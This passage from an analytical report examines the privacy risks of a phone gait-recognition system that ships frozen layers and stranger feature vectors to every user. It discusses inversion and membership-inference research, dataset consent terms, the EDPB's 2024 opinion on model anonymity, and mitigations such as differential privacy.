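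The feature vectors pose most of the privacy risk because each one describes a single recording. The weights reveal less, but they may still show whose data was used in training.

### What another user can recover

Everyone who installs the app gets both the frozen layers and the feature vectors, so the inversion methods used against split inference work here too. The gait system freezes two or three layers, while *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes an inversion method that recovered recognisable pictures after up to 42 convolutional layers, without any real training data.

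A recovered spectrogram doesn't include a person's name. The phone doesn't need names, so the cloud can remove all identifiers and shuffle the vectors.

But a person's walk can identify them. *IDNet* (Gadaleta and Rossi, 2016) presented a system that recognises people from phone motion signals, and the IDNet recordings come from that project. A curious user could enrol a colleague as the "owner" in the gait app, train the upper layers on half of the strangers' vectors, and check the other half for a match. A match would suggest that the colleague had taken part in the study.

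This search would often fail. Without retraining, the gait system accepted its owner only 1.1% of the time after a gap of months, so someone's current walk would probably not match a recording from years ago. The system also wrongly accepted up to 2.4% of strangers' walks in testing, which would mean as many as 24 false matches among 1,000 vectors.

Someone who already has the original recording can tell for certain whether its features are in the download by running it through the frozen layers and looking for an identical vector.

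### What the participants agreed to

The three gait datasets differ in who can obtain them and on what terms.

| Dataset | Participants | Access | Stated terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGill | 20 | Open download | None on the download page |
| IDNet | 50 | Public | Released for further research |
| ZJU | 153 in two sessions, 22 more in one | Signed agreement | Non-commercial use, no redistribution |

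McGill University's *Gait Dataset* includes a spreadsheet of each participant's gender, height, weight, clothing and shoes. Anyone can download the spreadsheet and the raw recordings, so inverting the feature vectors would give a user nothing new. Wang and colleagues' argument works here, although the download page has no information about what the participants agreed to.

Other researchers have already republished the IDNet recordings in altered form, in *Manifold learning for user profiling and identity verification using motion sensors*. A participant who changed their mind would struggle to get every copy deleted.

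ZJU is a harder case. According to the dataset's page, *ZJU-GaitAcc*, its makers agreed with the volunteers to release no specific personal information beyond the gait measurements. The *ZJU-GaitAcc Database Release Agreement* grants access to researchers case by case and forbids them to pass the data on "in any way or form whatsoever", even to another unit of the same company. If users can reconstruct the recordings from feature vectors, sending those vectors to every phone is arguably redistribution, and it would give the recordings to people who have not signed the agreement. Sending only weights might not count as passing on the data, but a commercial provider would still need permission to train on it.

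The terms of the MAREA Gait database also ban redistribution, and the Hasso Plattner Institute offers its DUO-GAIT recordings only for research and education. Wang and colleagues used their datasets for research and wrote that they needed no ethics approval because they collected no data from people. A company that put the same data into a product would be using it for a different purpose.

Business value is also the wrong measure of the harm, because a recording of someone's limp may be worthless to the company but sensitive to the person who limps. Wang and colleagues recognise this kind of risk elsewhere in their paper, where they warn that if every phone held a model trained to recognise many users, a malicious user might try to recover the other users' training data.

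### If the company uses its customers' walks

A company that can't use research datasets commercially may use its own customers' data instead. It would also have a technical reason to, since frozen layers usually worked better when they were trained on data from the same dataset as the owner's walks.

In that case, the data would no longer be public. Customers would have to upload their recordings, and the company would send feature vectors computed from them to every other customer. This would be worse than split inference, where only the cloud receives a customer's activations. Customers could still keep new recordings private only by declining to contribute.

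A request for permission to use people's data would have to explain clearly that other users might be able to recover it. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, give the example of an app that asks users to share data to help improve the product. Users may expect the developer to see their data, but not expect other users to be able to recover it.

### Finding participants from the weights

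If the cloud sends only weights, a user has no vectors to invert but can still use membership inference to check whether someone's recordings were used to train the shared layers.

In *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed an attack that needs only an encoder's feature vectors. They tested it on three versions of MoCo, a contrastive method that trains an encoder to produce similar vectors for two altered versions of the same picture. They noticed that training pictures tended to produce shorter vectors than new pictures did (a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers).

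The attacker measures the lengths for some known training pictures and other pictures, then fits a bell curve to each group. Suppose the training pictures have an average length of 10 and the others 12, both with a standard deviation of 1. A picture with a length of 10.5 is then about 2.7 times as likely under the first curve, so the attacker guesses it was in the training data.

With a ResNet-50 encoder and three image datasets, the attack was about 50% accurate against the first version of MoCo, no better than guessing. It reached 72 to 77% against the second and 91 to 98% against the third. Later versions generally produced more useful features, so better encoders tended to leak more.

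An attacker could prove less about one person than these figures suggest. With false alarms limited to one in a thousand, the attack found only 0.8 to 3.3% of the training pictures, even for the third version. Sun and colleagues trained each encoder for 2,000 passes through just 20,000 pictures, which probably made those pictures easier to detect. The attack was at most 78% accurate against an encoder that MoCo's makers released publicly. The pictures in that test that weren't used for training appear to have come from a different image collection, so the attack may partly have been telling the collections apart.

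Heart recordings resemble gait data more than photographs do, because each person contributes many similar stretches of signal. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) averaged each person's feature vectors and measured the distance from that average to the five nearest known participants. They scored this attack by the probability that it ranks a random participant above a random outsider, where guessing gives 0.5.

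For two contrastive encoders, the score was a perfect 1.00 in two small groups of patients and 0.66 to 0.75 in three other datasets. Encoders trained to fill in missing parts of the signal leaked less under this attack. The outsiders all came from other datasets, so the attack may have recognised a hospital's equipment instead of individual patients. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that linking someone to a hospital or study can also cause harm.

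An attacker can work out whose data was used in training without having the exact recordings. Li, Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning*, attacked networks that recognise the same person in different camera pictures. The networks grouped new pictures of training participants more tightly than pictures of strangers, which let the attack tell participants from strangers with 67% accuracy on one dataset and 74% on another. The attack usually detected a larger share of participants who had contributed many pictures than of those who had contributed few, which is a concern for gait datasets with long recordings of each person.

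For motion data, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* cites a membership attack that was up to 92% accurate against activity recognition with wearable devices, although that system used federated learning.

The risk from the gait system's weights is probably lower than most of these results suggest. The attacks on pictures and heart recordings used the output of complete encoders, while the phone receives only the early, more general layers of a network trained with softmax. Freezing three layers instead of two would bring the download closer to a complete encoder.

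Sending the feature vectors as well would make membership inference easier, because both Sun and colleagues' attack and the one on heart recordings need examples of known participants, which the vectors provide.

### The dispute over "public" data

Many researchers treat public data as free of privacy concerns. They train a model on public data, then fine-tune it on private data with differential privacy. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), a review, reports that several language models trained this way lost only a little accuracy.

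Pretraining can make a differentially private model much more accurate. Tramèr and colleagues cite a model trained with differential privacy on ImageNet alone that reached 39% accuracy with an ε of 8, compared with at least 87% for the best model without differential privacy. Another model, first trained on four billion pictures from the web, reached 87% with an ε of 1. But its privacy guarantee covered only ImageNet and did not protect the people in the web pictures.

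Tramèr and colleagues object to calling such models private. They give the example of a man they call Peter W., whose phone number the language model GPT-2 could complete. He had put the number in a document sent to the government, and it ended up in GPT-2's training data. If a company used differential privacy when fine-tuning GPT-2 on its customers' messages, the model could still reveal his number. Other people never chose to publish their data, such as those whose private chat someone else posted online.

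Tramèr and colleagues argue that training a model on data already online can add to the harm of posting it, because the model can spread information far beyond its original context. They compare this to doxing, in which someone collects scattered public details about a person and makes them easy to find. They present this as a moral argument and leave the legal question open.

A stronger reply is to train only on data that isn't sensitive, or whose subjects have agreed to this use. Tramèr and colleagues accept this solution if people understand the risks, but note that large models currently depend on huge web datasets, for which consent is hard to get.

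That difficulty hardly applies to gait. The layers that sped up training most came from the data of 19 other people in the McGill dataset, and a company could recruit that many volunteers for its product. The existing participants also knew that researchers were recording them, unlike many people whose data appears in web collections. They may not have agreed to commercial use, though, and the ZJU terms suggest that its volunteers did not.

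### When a model counts as anonymous in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, explained how this applies to trained models. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. To qualify, a model must meet two conditions for every person in the training data:

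- The likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood that someone could obtain it by querying the model, intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

Regulators judge both conditions case by case, considering all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download may therefore need to withstand more attacks than one that only employees can use. Differential privacy counts in a company's favour, as do tests against membership inference and reconstruction. However, the EDPB notes that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks it covered.

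A provider of the gait layers would have to assume that any user might examine the weights. The Opinion does not discuss feature vectors sent with a model, but they would be harder to defend as anonymous because each comes from one person's walk. The EDPB says information can relate to a person even in a form only a machine can read.

An app developer who gets the layers from another company also has some responsibility. If the layers still contain personal data, the developer should check where that data came from and whether a regulator or court has found that the supplier used it unlawfully. Being publicly accessible doesn't by itself make data lawful to use. For especially sensitive categories, the EDPB distinguishes between data that is merely accessible and data that people deliberately made public themselves.

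### Ways to expose fewer people

The simplest change is to send only the weights, which would also remove nearly all of the download. But the phone would then have no examples of strangers, and the one-class method, which doesn't need them, was barely better than guessing.

A compromise is to send far fewer vectors. With 20 recordings of the owner, the phone trains on 400 stranger pairs, so it can use at most 400 different stranger recordings in one training run. After three frozen layers, 400 vectors would take about one megabyte. They could all come from volunteers who had agreed to share their recordings with every user of the app. The company would have to pay for new recordings, and it couldn't recall vectors already on people's phones if a volunteer withdrew.

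Synthetic walks would avoid sending anyone's real recordings. But the generator has to learn from real walks and might copy some of them, so the company would need to test for copying. Unrealistic walks would also make the lock less secure, just as fake feature vectors from a malicious cloud would.

Differential privacy can protect the people whose walks train the shared layers, but it doesn't protect feature vectors that the cloud later computes from real recordings. As with the owner's recordings, the guarantee would have to cover everything a person contributed. In a dataset of 20 people, each person supplies about 5% of the data, and adding enough noise to hide any one of them would probably make the layers much less useful. Differential privacy therefore suits a company with thousands of volunteers.
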